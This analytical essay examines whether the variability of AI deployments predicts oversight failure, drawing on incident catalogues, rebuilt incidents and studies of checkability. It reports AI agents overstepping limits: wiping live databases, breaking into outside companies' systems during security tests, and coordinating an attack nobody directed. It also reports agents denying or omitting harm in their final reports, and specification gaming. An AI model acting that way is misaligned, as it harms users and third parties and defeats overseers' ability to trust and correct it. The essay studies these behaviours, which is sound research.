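METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Of its 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

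Twenty-one of the 24 public cases come from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its models. This probably reflects Anthropic's level of disclosure more than its agents' bad behavior. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

### Failures per what?

Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of their 547 failures. It is tempting to conclude that these tasks are especially dangerous, but that depends on how much of the agents' work they make up. If a share a of failures comes from some kind of work, and that work is a share b of all use, its failure rate relative to everything else is

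(a / b) / [(1 − a) / (1 − b)].

With a at 65%, the answer could go either way.

| Bug fixing and setup as a share of use | Their failure rate relative to other work |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 times as high |
| 65% | the same |
| 80% | less than half as high |

An issue tracker doesn't record the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show which row is right. The other incident catalogues have the same gap. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't provide failure rates, because it is a selection of public disclosures with no count of deployments or agent runs. For 390 of its 487 records, the source doesn't report how any safeguards performed, so the registry also can't show how often oversight was tried and failed.

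Of the five collections, only the one Tang and colleagues built from session logs can be used to calculate how often incidents occur, because it includes the total number of sessions and developer messages. They found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. They can also compare agents that work inside a code editor with agents that run from the command line. Developers tend to supervise editor agents closely and give command-line agents broader jobs, which can include deploying code and calling outside services.

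Editor agents broke down more often than command-line agents, but the size of the gap depends on whether breakdowns are counted per message or per session. Editor agents had 0.132 breakdowns per developer message, and command-line agents had 0.051. But a message to a command-line agent often sets off more work, so the two rates don't cover equal amounts of work. The gap is much smaller per session, at 0.85 breakdowns for editor agents and 0.68 for command-line agents. These rates come from the published percentages, which imply about 10,400 breakdowns in 12,231 editor sessions and 5,700 in 8,343 command-line sessions.

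The order reverses for damage that reached external systems. The same percentages imply about 1.2 cases per thousand editor sessions and 4.1 per thousand command-line sessions. This modestly supports the idea that output breadth matters, since agents with more kinds of action open to them damaged external systems more often. It doesn't suggest that they failed more often overall. The counts are small (about 15 and 34 cases), and Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

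A bigger problem with using these sessions to test the hypothesis is that the researchers could see a breakdown only if the developer objected, and a developer who objects is often overseeing the agent successfully. If an agent made a faulty change and nobody noticed, the log would contain no sign of it. This collection, the only one with a good denominator, therefore mostly counts errors that people caught. The catalogues that include uncaught errors have no denominator.

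### Rebuilding the incidents

An experiment avoids the exposure problem because the experimenter sets the number of runs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline and runs current agents on them.

The researchers checked each of 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records and found two more that conflicted with their sources. The headline on one of these two attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's own investigation found that people were responsible. The researchers kept the 199 incidents that a source confirmed and in which the agent had chosen the harmful action.

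Seventy-two of the recorded incidents caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In contrast, researchers attacked the system in 88 of the collection's 89 deliberate demonstrations of failure. The most common causes of harm in ordinary use were that the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong folder or account (23 cases), or had the authority to take a serious step that nobody checked (21 cases). Language models assigned these labels. Another model labelled the 72 cases without access to the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause.

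The number of qualifying incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. People also used agents more, so the rise doesn't mean agents became less safe. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

A rebuild has a task, a hazard and a harm that a program can detect. In the version of the Replit case, a user reports that the search function in a demo app is broken, during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. A matched control has the same task and the same freeze, but its tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard is

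τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

A program inspects the database afterwards, because the agents' reports can't be trusted. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

The researchers made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, usually three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. In the Replit rebuild, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

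The researchers designed the controls to make the harm impossible, and before running the models they checked that even a deliberately reckless program couldn't cause it. The 1% confirms that the rebuilds isolate the hazard, but it doesn't mean that agents are safe 99% of the time. The 18% to 33% doesn't estimate how often agents do damage at work either, because every one of those sessions had a known trap on the normal route to finishing the task.

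Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the incident in 89% of their 108 rebuilds. That figure includes rebuilds that they had to change first. None of the five main models caused harm in 51 of the original rebuilds, and the researchers reproduced 39 of those by trying older or weaker models, giving agents more turns, or restoring details that the first version had left out. In 23 of the 39, the only change was an older or weaker model, so current models may have stopped making those mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers tested separately on 63 of the rebuilds, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same rebuilds.

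Rebuilding an incident also involves guesswork. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the written records alone, only 6 of its versions matched the first ones on whether the harm recurred. In the Replit rebuild, the agent ran a routine set of tests, but in SaaStr's account it ran destructive commands after seeing empty results. The rebuild is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but it can't establish what happened that day. Two commercial coding products, tried three times each on the same rebuild, asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing.

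### Warnings that name the hazard

The researchers then tried to find out why agents took the harmful step. For each model, they chose the 7 to 11 rebuilds it had failed at least twice in three attempts, changed one thing at a time, and reran the sessions. Some changes applied only to rebuilds that contained a rule or a safe alternative.

| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
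|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| The user restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| A safe method exists but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the full warning stated that running the tests would drop the live database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, warnings of this kind cut harm to 1 session in 40, while a note that gave only the fact left it at 58% of sessions. Restating the rule helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience with instructions in capital letters. The neutral note was as long as the full warning but didn't mention the hazard, so the warning didn't work merely by interrupting the agent.

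In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard before it acted. One example was a list of zero-size files, which were placeholders for photos stored online. An agent that copies such placeholders and then deletes the originals loses the photos. The agent did not identify the hazard in its own text before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions. Both commercial products also failed the placeholder rebuild every time.

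In a finer experiment, the model from each of 208 sessions chose again five times at its first harmful step, with one edit to what it could see. At least one edit halved the harm in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had included the harmful step or led the agent towards it, or the agent had never seen the hazard. But warnings didn't work for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions even though it could see the hazard, and no edit changed that.

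People can only warn an agent about hazards they already know about. Wang and colleagues knew about the hazards they tested because each incident had already happened. Lemkin could not have warned the agent about the shared database, because he thought there were two databases. The researchers also tried requiring a user's approval, and no model caused harm in its 27 sessions. But the user was a program that approved only what the task required, whereas some human users tire of permission requests and click through them. Requiring approval also slowed the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

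### The request or its surroundings

In most of these incidents, the user had asked for something ordinary, such as repairing a search function or sorting an inbox, and the agent encountered a danger in its surroundings that it hadn't recognised. Variety in an agent's surroundings therefore seems to predict harm better than variety in the requests it receives. A log of Lemkin's requests, for example, would have shown a fairly narrow project and nothing about the shared database.

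This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because input breadth includes surrounding conditions as well as requests. But the easiest way to measure input breadth, sorting requests into kinds, could miss the part that matters most for an agent. An overseer would also have to count the different databases, folders, accounts and tools the agent encounters, and record how they are connected.

Wang and colleagues found that differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. Each rebuild has its own task and surroundings, so the 75% combines the effects of both. The matched controls are better evidence because they keep the task fixed and change only the hazard. The request still has some influence. In 63 of the 208 harmful sessions, removing the request for the dangerous step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the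 harm.

Tang and colleagues found that trouble tends to stay with a project. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session on the same code had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without one. Malformed commands and wrong file paths were especially persistent. When two consecutive sessions both had problems, an error of this kind was about four times as likely in the second if the first had one. A badly arranged project would produce this pattern, but the same developer usually returns too, so the project may not explain all of it.

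None of these studies varied the number of different environments an agent worked in. A company with one project and one shared database has very little variety, yet its agent could still wipe the live data on the first day. The rebuilds show that a single unrecognised hazard can be enough to cause a failure. Variety would make this worse if overseers missed more hazards because they had more places to inspect. That is a reasonable inference, but someone could test it by giving the same overseers either one project or fifty to make safe and counting the hazards they overlook.

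### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies and a government institute were testing how well models could attack computer systems. In July, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents this way, some on impossible tasks. The agents had considerable freedom to choose their methods. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared service that nobody had assigned to them for this purpose. According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, 700 joined an attack that no person directed, and it reached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

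*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how the warning signs failed to reach the right people. OpenAI's security staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack and advised that the test could continue. The people who led a later response didn't know about the board. OpenAI has since reported that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this monitoring wasn't running during the test. Singh objects to saying the agents had "gone rogue" because the phrase shifts attention from the company that set the conditions.

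ROGUE-AI includes a small re-creation of how the agents began to communicate. Half of the 70 agents couldn't finish their work because a key they needed had gone to another agent. Of those 35, 11 asked for help on a shared message board when a configuration file listed it. None of the 70 posted anything when the same line listed a read-only page instead, although the board was still running. As in the database case, a small difference in the agents' surroundings changed what they did, while their tasks stayed the same.

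OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the review found three occasions earlier in the year when models had broken into outside companies' systems without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one of these, the model stopped after recognising that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. Axios adds that the models in both companies' incidents appeared to be pursuing their assigned tasks rather than goals of their own.

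On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had internet access by design and was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributes the recent incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned towards conclusions that suited the task and were willing to take harmful actions.

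In all of these cases, the agent had a fairly narrow assignment but a very wide choice of actions. That fits the view that output breadth makes agents harder to oversee. But the assignments in these tests were to attack things, so the incidents provide little evidence about how often an ordinary coding agent would do anything similar.

### How long the failures stayed hidden

The hypothesis concerns how long failures last as well as how often they occur. The evidence on duration is limited but suggestive. Lemkin discovered the deletion when he came back to his project. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up a database costing $375 a month for a small development project. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

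Anthropic took even longer, about seven months, to find one of its incidents. SecurityWeek reports that the company's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed had involved internet access. Anthropic says the review missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which it noticed in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by a model. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

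The company already had the evidence in its records, but the set that reviewers searched didn't include the January transcript. Like Lemkin with his database, the overseers were wrong about a basic fact of the agent's environment, namely which tests could reach the internet. Variety may have contributed, since a company that runs many kinds of test has more settings to track. But the simpler explanation is that nobody had looked until another company's announcement gave them a reason to.

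In these cases, how quickly people noticed the damage seems to have depended on where it appeared. Users can't easily overlook the loss of their own database. An oversized server works normally, so people notice the problem only when they read the bill, and a break-in at another company may leave no sign that the tester would come across. The invoice reader's errors could also go unnoticed if it overpaid a supplier who didn't complain.

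Delays in finding failures also distort the catalogues, which can include only failures that somebody has found. If half of the failures of some kind take more than six months to find, a catalogue published today will contain less than half of those that occurred in the past six months. If failures in varied deployments take longer to find, as the hypothesis predicts, recent records would make those deployments look safer than they are.

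## Other explanations: checkability, task length, authority and training pressure

The coding agent also differs from the invoice reader in ways other than variability that could make it harder to oversee. Its jobs take longer, its mistakes are harder to spot and undo, it relies on systems that other people run, and its developer has probably trained it intensively to pass tests. Variability is a useful predictor only if it still predicts where oversight fails among deployments that are alike in these other respects.

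### How easily someone can check the work

Checkability has the simplest mechanism. An overseer who can quickly tell whether an answer is right can catch errors that nobody foresaw.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands tasks to an AI system and decides how much effort to spend checking the results. The paper suggests 1 − e^(−αs) as one possible formula for the chance of catching an error with effort s, where α is the worker's skill at finding errors. It treats α as a property of the worker, but work that is easier to check would also raise α.

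Let q be the system's error rate, V the value to the worker of catching an error (after the cost of redoing the task), and c the cost of a minute's checking. The worker chooses s to maximise

qV(1 − e^(−αs)) − cs.

At the best choice of s, the worker misses a share e^(−αs) = c/(αqV) of the errors. Multiplying by q gives c/(αV), the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through. If c/(αV) is larger than q, checking isn't worth the time, and every error gets through.

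Suppose checking costs 1 euro a minute and catching an error is worth 50 euros. If a minute's checking catches 63% of errors (α = 1), 2% of outputs are wrong and get through, whether the system's error rate is 10% or 3%, because the worker spends less time checking the better system. If a minute catches only about 10% of errors (α = 0.1), checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above c/(αV) = 20%, so a worker whose system is wrong 10% of the time doesn't check at all.

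Variability doesn't appear in the formula, but it could lower α, because a reviewer who sees a new kind of output each time can't develop a routine. Variability would then cause failures by making work harder to check. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate.

### Proofs that a machine can check

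Formal proofs are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a wide range of outputs makes a system hard to oversee. Each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. With only ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred steps. Yet a program can check any one of them, so the overseer doesn't have to anticipate the proof or even understand it.

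In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. A proof checker rejects a step that doesn't follow, so the faulty argument had presumably not passed one as written. If so, the machine-checked and unchecked parts of the release both contained very varied work, but the errors turned up in the unchecked part. Confirming this pattern would require error rates for both parts.

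Even with a proof checker, someone has to specify the goal correctly. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so someone who overlooks this can end up with a valid proof of the wrong statement. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, though, so a person can read it carefully. The checker also examines only the proof, so it wouldn't detect that an agent had broken into a server to get more computing power, which an agent could do and still hand in a correct proof.

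One counterexample can't refute a claim about averages. But a regulator who ranks systems by a single variability score could put a proof-writing system near the top of the inspection list, even though its outputs are among the easiest to verify.

Perrow separated the number of exceptions in a job from how easily workers can analyse them. A similar classification of AI systems can use checkability as its second dimension.

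| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Low variability** | Bank machines that read the amounts on cheques | Epic's sepsis model |
| **High variability** | OpenAI's model, when it writes formal proofs | ChatGPT, when it gives advice |

A bank can check the amount on a cheque by comparing the figures with the words. The sepsis model is in the top row only because its format is fixed, but the correct answers needed to check it arrive late.

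Oversight should fail most often in the bottom row if failure depends on variability, and in the right-hand column if it depends on checkability. Hospitals had widely adopted the sepsis model by the time outside researchers reported its poor results at Michigan, whereas OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. This favours checkability only weakly, because mathematicians were also paying unusual attention to OpenAI's release, and someone else could fill the table with examples that support the opposite conclusion.

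### Open-ended research

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Some of its evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In that study, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a conference.

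The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the two questions. By contrast, agents have beaten expert humans at several automatically scored research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

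Oversight worked in this experiment, because the reviewers recognised both papers as poor. But they were experts on the exact question, and grading at this depth takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Ordinary peer review is faster but much less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

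The agent also sent its drafts to automated reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Reading those reviews would have warned a supervisor with little effort, though the warning would be weak if the automated reviewers reject nearly everything.

These results don't separate checkability from output breadth. An open-ended question allows more kinds of answer than a task with one score, so both explanations predict that the open-ended work will go worse.

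OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human help. The estimated rate varied more with the kind of work than with task length. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

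Checkability doesn't obviously explain the gap between 79% and 25%, since an engineer can run serving code and measure its speed. Variability might explain it, because monitoring a training run probably involves familiar measurements and a few kinds of response. But the monitoring tasks may also be easier, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation could account for some of the improvement since March, when the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23%.

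A high success rate also doesn't mean that a system is easy to oversee. When serving code crashes, the failure is obvious, but an agent that overlooks a problem in a training run reports that there isn't one. So the researchers might find it harder to oversee the work that succeeds 79% of the time. Checking can also become most of the job. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which agents updated scientific programs, and much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results.

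### Long tasks and messy ones

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Longer tasks also leave longer records, so an overseer has to read more to find each error.

The best-known evidence on task length is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The logarithm of the human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success.

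They also scored the longer tasks by how many of 16 "messiness" factors each had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from task length alone (R² = 0.25). Few of the factors concern variability, as a rough grouping shows.

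| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Variability | The environment changes by itself; the situation is unusual |
| Stating the goal and checking the work | Scoring isn't fully automatic; the agent has no ready way to check its answer; the instructions don't fully explain the scoring; unstated requirements count; causes are hard to trace |
| Scarcity and reversibility | A key resource can run out; the task is hard to reset; early mistakes are likely to be permanent |
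| Other agents and processes | An adversary exploits weaknesses; several things need coordinating in real time |
| Other | The problem comes from real life; the agent must seek information, modify itself or its tools, or improve itself |

Even the two factors in the first row describe a single task, so none of the 16 measures how much an agent's tasks differ from one another. The analysis uses only the total score, so it can't show which factors caused the drop in success. Kwa and colleagues add that they chose factors they expected to be hard for current models, so the score may look more predictive for those models than it would for older or newer ones.

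Messiness didn't seem to slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, models' success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the tasks. If that continued, models would keep getting better at messy work, though it would remain harder than clean work of the same length.

Different things may confuse an AI model and its overseer. In one small test, METR replaced informative file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less guidance on where to look. OpenAI's o1 did slightly better on average with the messier version, while people did much worse. This was only one task, but it illustrates why a model's success rate is a poor substitute for measuring how well people can supervise it.

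In a 2026 reanalysis of METR's tasks, an analyst tried to identify which task properties affect how well models perform. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 factors, including whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether mistakes were reversible and whether the task resembled typical training material. The analyst then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four newer models did than the task's length predicted.

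The three factors the analyst had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only one factor, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

This doesn't rule out checkability, because METR's tasks all have automatic scoring or something close to it, so they differ little in how easy they are to check. The result may also be compatible with METR's, because adding up 16 weak signals can produce a visible trend even when none of them is strong enough to detect separately. But the two analyses used different ratings and models, so this is only one possible explanation.

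Task length is also a limited predictor. METR has found that the tasks models complete with a 50% success rate are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It also warns that if an agent needs half as many interventions, each may take more human work, because the remaining failures are more complex. Overseers of longer tasks could therefore intervene less often without having less work.

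### What a system can do, and what anyone can undo

Suppose two companies use the same invoice reader. One lets it pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros, and the other has a clerk release every payment. The invoices are equally varied, but an error leads immediately to a wrong payment at the first company, while the clerk can still stop it at the second. Holding payments for three days would remove much of this difference. Overseers have more time to catch errors when actions are reversible, so even a slow monitor may be good enough.

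The rebuilt incidents in ROGUE-AI support this mechanism, since agents given the same request wiped live records only when their tests could reach the live database. Authority is easy to confuse with output breadth because each new permission adds a possible action. An agent that can read twenty folders has more options than one that can delete a single database, but it can do far less damage.

Authority probably predicts harm better than it predicts missed errors. If researchers count only failures that hurt somebody, systems with more authority will appear to have worse oversight even when their overseers miss the same share of errors. Overseers may also watch these systems more closely, which would lower the share of errors they miss, though each missed error would still do more harm.

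### Depending on other people

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is when the worker has a clear objective, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people or activities.

Their example is a human resources employee who has to determine colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. These sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential.

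An AI system that did only this would have very low output breadth, since it returns a date. But checking the date could take nearly as long as doing the work, because the checker would have to consult the same scattered sources. The number of people involved isn't a good measure of this difficulty. Barres and colleagues point out that a task can involve many people and need little coordination if their work is mostly independent.

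Evaluations rarely cover these conditions. Barres and colleagues describe organisational work along six dimensions: how activities depend on each other, who has information, who has authority, timing, conflicting interests and changes during the work. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, 118 (23%) claim to include any of them. The paper doesn't measure how much each dimension lowers success. The best evidence on this is probably Hua and Lian's experiment, in which agents met fewer criteria when they had to find their own files.

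Organisational difficulty partly overlaps with variability, because one of its six dimensions, change during the work, is one source of unpredictability. The other five could stay the same for years. A company that processes identical forms through six departments may have a very predictable system that is still hard to check.

### Training to score well

The training pressure behind specification gaming, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found to raise its rate, is another rival predictor.

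Training pressure complicates the case for checkability. METR notes that developers can use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning, and that they train models extensively this way. Models are therefore likely to get more practice at work that is easier to score, which also puts them under more pressure to find loopholes in the scoring.

The effect should depend on how complete the check is. A proof checker examines everything that makes a proof valid, so searching harder for a proof it will accept leads to more valid proofs. Software tests cover only some of what a customer wants, so an agent can pass them by doing only that part, as the compiler with the lookup table did. Automatic scoring therefore doesn't necessarily make a deployment safe to leave unsupervised, and a study that equates it with checkability could wrongly conclude that checkability doesn't help.

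Training pressure is also hard for outsiders to measure. A company that buys a coding agent usually doesn't know which tests the developer trained it on. But the company can keep some of its own tests secret and see whether the agent does much worse on them.

### A study that could separate the explanations

The unit of analysis should be the deployment, not the model, and researchers would measure each property before counting any failures.

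| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Input breadth and unpredictability | Effective number of kinds and Good-Turing estimate, from three months of logs with fixed labels, plus how much the mix changed between months |
| Output breadth | Kinds of action the permissions allow, and the spread of answers to repeated inputs |
| Checkability | How long outside experts take to judge 50 outputs with known answers, and how often they are right |
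| Length | Number of actions per task, and the time a person would need |
| Authority and reversibility | Largest possible loss from one action, and the share of actions nobody could undo within a day |
| Dependence on others | Share of tasks that need information or approval from outside the team |
| Training pressure | The gap between scores on tests the developer has seen and on secret ones |

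For agents, the logs should cover their surroundings as well as the requests.

Failures are harder to measure than the predictors. If researchers wait for incidents to come to light, hard-to-check deployments will look safer than they are. Expert audits have the same weakness, because auditors will also overlook errors that are hard to spot. Researchers should therefore measure failures mainly with planted errors. They would insert about 100 known errors into each deployment's normal stream of work, record how many the overseers catch and how quickly, and remove the rest before they do harm. Random audits would still help find real errors of kinds nobody thought to plant.

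The study should report both the number of missed errors per thousand actions, estimated from the audits, and the share of planted errors that overseers miss, because the first measure alone doesn't show whether oversight works. Suppose one system errs in 10% of its actions and its overseers catch 90% of the errors, while another errs in 1% and its overseers catch none. Both have ten uncaught errors per thousand actions, but only the second has no working oversight.

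A suitable model for the planted errors is

log μ = log N + β₀ + β₁V + β₂C + …,

where μ is the expected number of missed errors, N is the number planted, V is variability and C is checkability. The remaining terms are the other rivals and controls for industry, company size, the model used, time since launch and spending on oversight. If V has a standard deviation of 1, then e^β₁ is the factor by which missed errors rise when variability rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. The researchers should also enter the three parts of variability separately, because a single score could hide opposite effects.

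Researchers should fit the model twice, once with variability alone and once with all the rival explanations added. If variability predicts failures only when checkability is left out, variability may cause failures by making outputs harder to check, or it may be common in work that is hard to check anyway. The survey can't distinguish these two possibilities.

A random sample would contain few deployments like the sepsis model or the proof writer, because varied work is usually hard to check. Researchers should therefore recruit equal numbers for each cell of the two-by-two table. Otherwise the study would have to be much larger. Suppose the rival explanations account for 64% of the variation in V, and the logarithm of the miss rate has a standard deviation of 1 after controlling for every predictor. The standard error of β₁ is then about 1/√(0.36n) for n deployments, which is 0.083 for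 400 deployments and 0.059 for 800.

The researchers also have to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. If they choose a 20% increase in missed errors per standard deviation of variability, they can conclude that variability adds nothing useful when the whole 95% confidence interval for e^β₁ lies below 1.2. If variability truly had no effect, they would have about a 59% chance of reaching that conclusion with 400 deployments and about 87% with 800.

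The result refutes the original hypothesis only if variability, as the only predictor in the model, does not predict the share of planted errors missed, the rate of uncaught errors per thousand actions or the time taken to find them. If variability stops predicting these only after the rival explanations are added, varied deployments do fail more often or for longer, but an overseer can predict those failures just as well from the other properties.

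## Whether narrowing a deployment makes it easier to oversee

If variability makes oversight fail, overseers should miss a smaller share of a system's errors once they make its work more uniform. The invoice reader's owners could test this by accepting invoices only from suppliers whose layouts it already reads well. If they still missed the same share of its errors, variability probably wasn't the problem. If they missed a smaller share, variability might have been the cause, but narrowing a deployment nearly always changes something else that could also explain the improvement.

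### Four ways to narrow

Owners can restrict the inputs a system accepts, the form of its outputs, or its tools and permissions. They can also send exceptions to people.

| Way to narrow | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict inputs | The invoice reader accepts only familiar layouts | The remaining work is easier |
| Restrict the form of outputs | The retailer's chatbot chooses among 40 approved replies | Staff can check every reply in advance |
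| Restrict tools and permissions | The coding agent can read the live database but not change it | Mistakes do less damage |
| Send exceptions to people | A clerk handles every credit note | A person sees the hardest cases |

Narrowing is a poor test of the hypothesis because it also changes other things, as the right-hand column shows. If the chatbot with 40 replies causes less trouble, that could be because it has fewer outputs or because staff have checked them all. An agent with read-only access has fewer possible actions, but it also has less authority.

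The methods also differ in reliability. A fixed output format doesn't guarantee correct values, since the "total" field will accept 10,000 when the right figure is 1,000. Restricting inputs requires the owners to recognise which ones to refuse, and an invoice that uses a comma as a decimal point looks much like any other. Restricting permissions is usually more dependable, because an agent that has no way to change the live database can't delete it, whatever the user types.

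### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction is one way to decide which cases to send to people. The system gives its answer to each input x a confidence score g(x) and returns the answer only if the score reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise, a person takes the case. The share of cases the system handles is P(g(x) ≥ τ), and its error rate on those cases is P(wrong | g(x) ≥ τ). Raising τ lowers the share handled and also lowers the error rate, as long as the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

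Suppose the invoice reader sorts 10,000 invoices by confidence. A clerk could read any of them, but would need longer for the smudged and handwritten ones.

| Confidence | Invoices | Errors by the system | Clerk's time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 30 (0.5%) | 1 minute |
| Medium | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 2 minutes |
| Low | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 6 minutes |

The owners can then choose where to set the threshold.

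| Invoices the system handles | Share handled | Error rate on those | Clerk's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 4% | 0 |
| High and medium confidence | 90% | 1.7% | 100 |
| High confidence only | 60% | 0.5% | 200 |
| None | 0% | n/a | 300 |

When the system handles 90% of the invoices, the clerk's work falls by only two-thirds, because the remaining invoices take the longest. A manager who cut the clerk's hours by 90% would leave 30 hours for a 100-hour job. The clerk will probably also make more mistakes on these invoices. If they misread 5% of them, that adds 50 errors to the system's 150, for a total of 200, which is still half of what the system would have made alone.

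The best threshold depends on what errors and checks cost. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of passing an invoice to a clerk who is always right. The system should answer when (1 − p)L is less than c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c/L. If an error costs 50 euros and a check costs 2, the threshold is 96%. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970.

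This arrangement relies on the confidence score. A system that has never processed a decimal comma may misread a foreign invoice with 99% confidence. The clerk would never see that invoice, because nobody reviews high-confidence answers, so the owners should also check a random sample of them. Confidence can also be a poor guide for language models, as Xu and colleagues found with their deception questions.

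### Photographs that the test refuses to read

A test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, restricts both inputs and outputs and sends the exceptions to specialists. In 2018 the FDA authorised the test, then called IDx-DR, to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. It was for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it worked with one model of camera. The software rejects photographs of poor quality. For the rest, it gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or repeat the test in a year.

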